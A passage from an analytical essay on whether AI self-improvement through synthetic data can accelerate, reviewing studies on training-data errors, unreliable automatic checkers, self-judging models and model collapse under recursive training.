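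Ordinary human mistakes in training data also did harm. Zhu and Kang found errors in 62% of 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5 to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. Five newer training algorithms that should have coped better with errors didn't help.

The two results are consistent if J is calculated separately for each problem. When an answer key is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer to that problem and accepts some wrong ones, so J is below zero for that problem even if the average across all problems is high. Random errors slow the loop down, but systematic errors like these limit how good the data can get, because the checker makes the same mistake every time and more training won't correct it.

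Checks could also become less reliable as the data improves. Rad and colleagues expect software tests to cover less of what matters on harder programming problems, until passing them is almost no evidence that a program is correct. There are already signs of this on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. According to Reed, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that its automatic graders accept.

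If the speed of improvement is proportional to J, and each doubling of data quality lowers J by a fifth, then ψ rises from 1 to about 1.32 and the data return falls from 0.40 to 0.30. That removes nearly all of the margin for acceleration in the two-loop example. Davidson's equal handicap is therefore most likely to fail for data that depends on unreliable checks. Computer-checkable proofs avoid this problem, but they cover only part of what a research model needs to know.

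### Can the checker improve too?

The data loop could slow if better models are not also better checkers. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng and colleagues trained a model on summaries written by Llama-2. The model was worse when the stronger Llama-3 selected the summaries than when Llama-2 selected its own.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* tested models on puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, without giving them the answers during training. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 31.0% to 40.7% by training on its own judgements. A second round raised this to 43.3% at best. When the second round used the true answers instead, the score rose to 53.2%. Most of the possible improvement in the second round therefore depended on information the model couldn't supply.

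Larger models did much better. A 12-billion-parameter model that criticised and revised its own solutions reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% when trained with the true answers. A 1-billion-parameter model hardly improved. In *Tool-R0* (2026), models wrote their own tasks for learning to use software tools. Smaller models usually peaked around the third of five rounds, while a larger one was still improving at the end. This is some evidence that more capable models have a higher limit. But like most studies of teacher models, these two compare models of different sizes, so they don't show how much software improvements alone would help.

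If the checker stays fixed, it eventually determines the result. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a simple statistical model that repeatedly generates data, filters it and retrains. Filtering reduces random error, so the first rounds usually help. Over many rounds, however, the model converges on whatever the checker treats as correct, so if the checker is slightly wrong, progress levels off or reverses.

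The same thing happened with a model trained to draw handwritten digits. It started with 500 real images, and in each of 40 rounds a checker kept the most realistic tenth of its output. The best score was 21.2 (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. However, the best checker had been trained on those 60,000 images, so its filtering passed on information that people had already collected. Weaker checkers led to an earlier plateau, and some made the images worse.

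In a takeoff model, a fixed, imperfect checker caps Q. The cap rises if each generation of models provides a better checker, or if the lab keeps adding information from experiments and experts. Acceleration can continue only if the cap rises quickly enough.

### Training on model output again and again

Training models on unfiltered model output can make them worse, not just stop them from improving. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models made more errors and wrote increasingly odd text. The researchers call this model collapse.

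When each model trains on the previous model's output, rare cases disappear first. If a case makes up one millionth of the data and a model generates 100,000 examples, that case will probably be missing, and the next model can't learn that it exists. Over enough rounds, only common patterns remain. The growth of Q would then be negative, which the data-quality law can't produce as written.

Keeping human data in the training set mostly prevents model collapse. When Shumailov and colleagues retained a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur when new synthetic data was added to the real data instead of replacing it. Adding data is closer to what labs do, since they have no reason to delete their human text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a proof that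 training stays stable if the share of real data is high enough.

However, a model can avoid collapse without improving. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) summarises an earlier result called strong model collapse, in which even a small share of synthetic data leaves an error that no amount of further data removes. That result is about how good a model can become, and it doesn't apply to data that a reliable checker has filtered.

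The effect of training on synthetic data depends on the kind of data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compared ordinary web text with synthetic text for models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, a mix of one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased pages on their own were no faster than web text, and synthetic textbooks on their own were clearly worse. The study covered only one round of generation, so it couldn't show whether losses build up over repeated rounds.

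A strict filter can remove variety along with mistakes. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that organisations with little data of their own can speed up model collapse by using that narrow data to select samples. A lab that keeps only the solutions its checker scores highest could have the same problem on a larger scale.

A lab in a software intelligence explosion would still have its human text, so the simplest form of model collapse is unlikely. But that text would contain nothing about techniques that AI had invented a month earlier. The lab would have to run experiments to learn about those, and the number it could run depends on a stock of chips that isn't growing.
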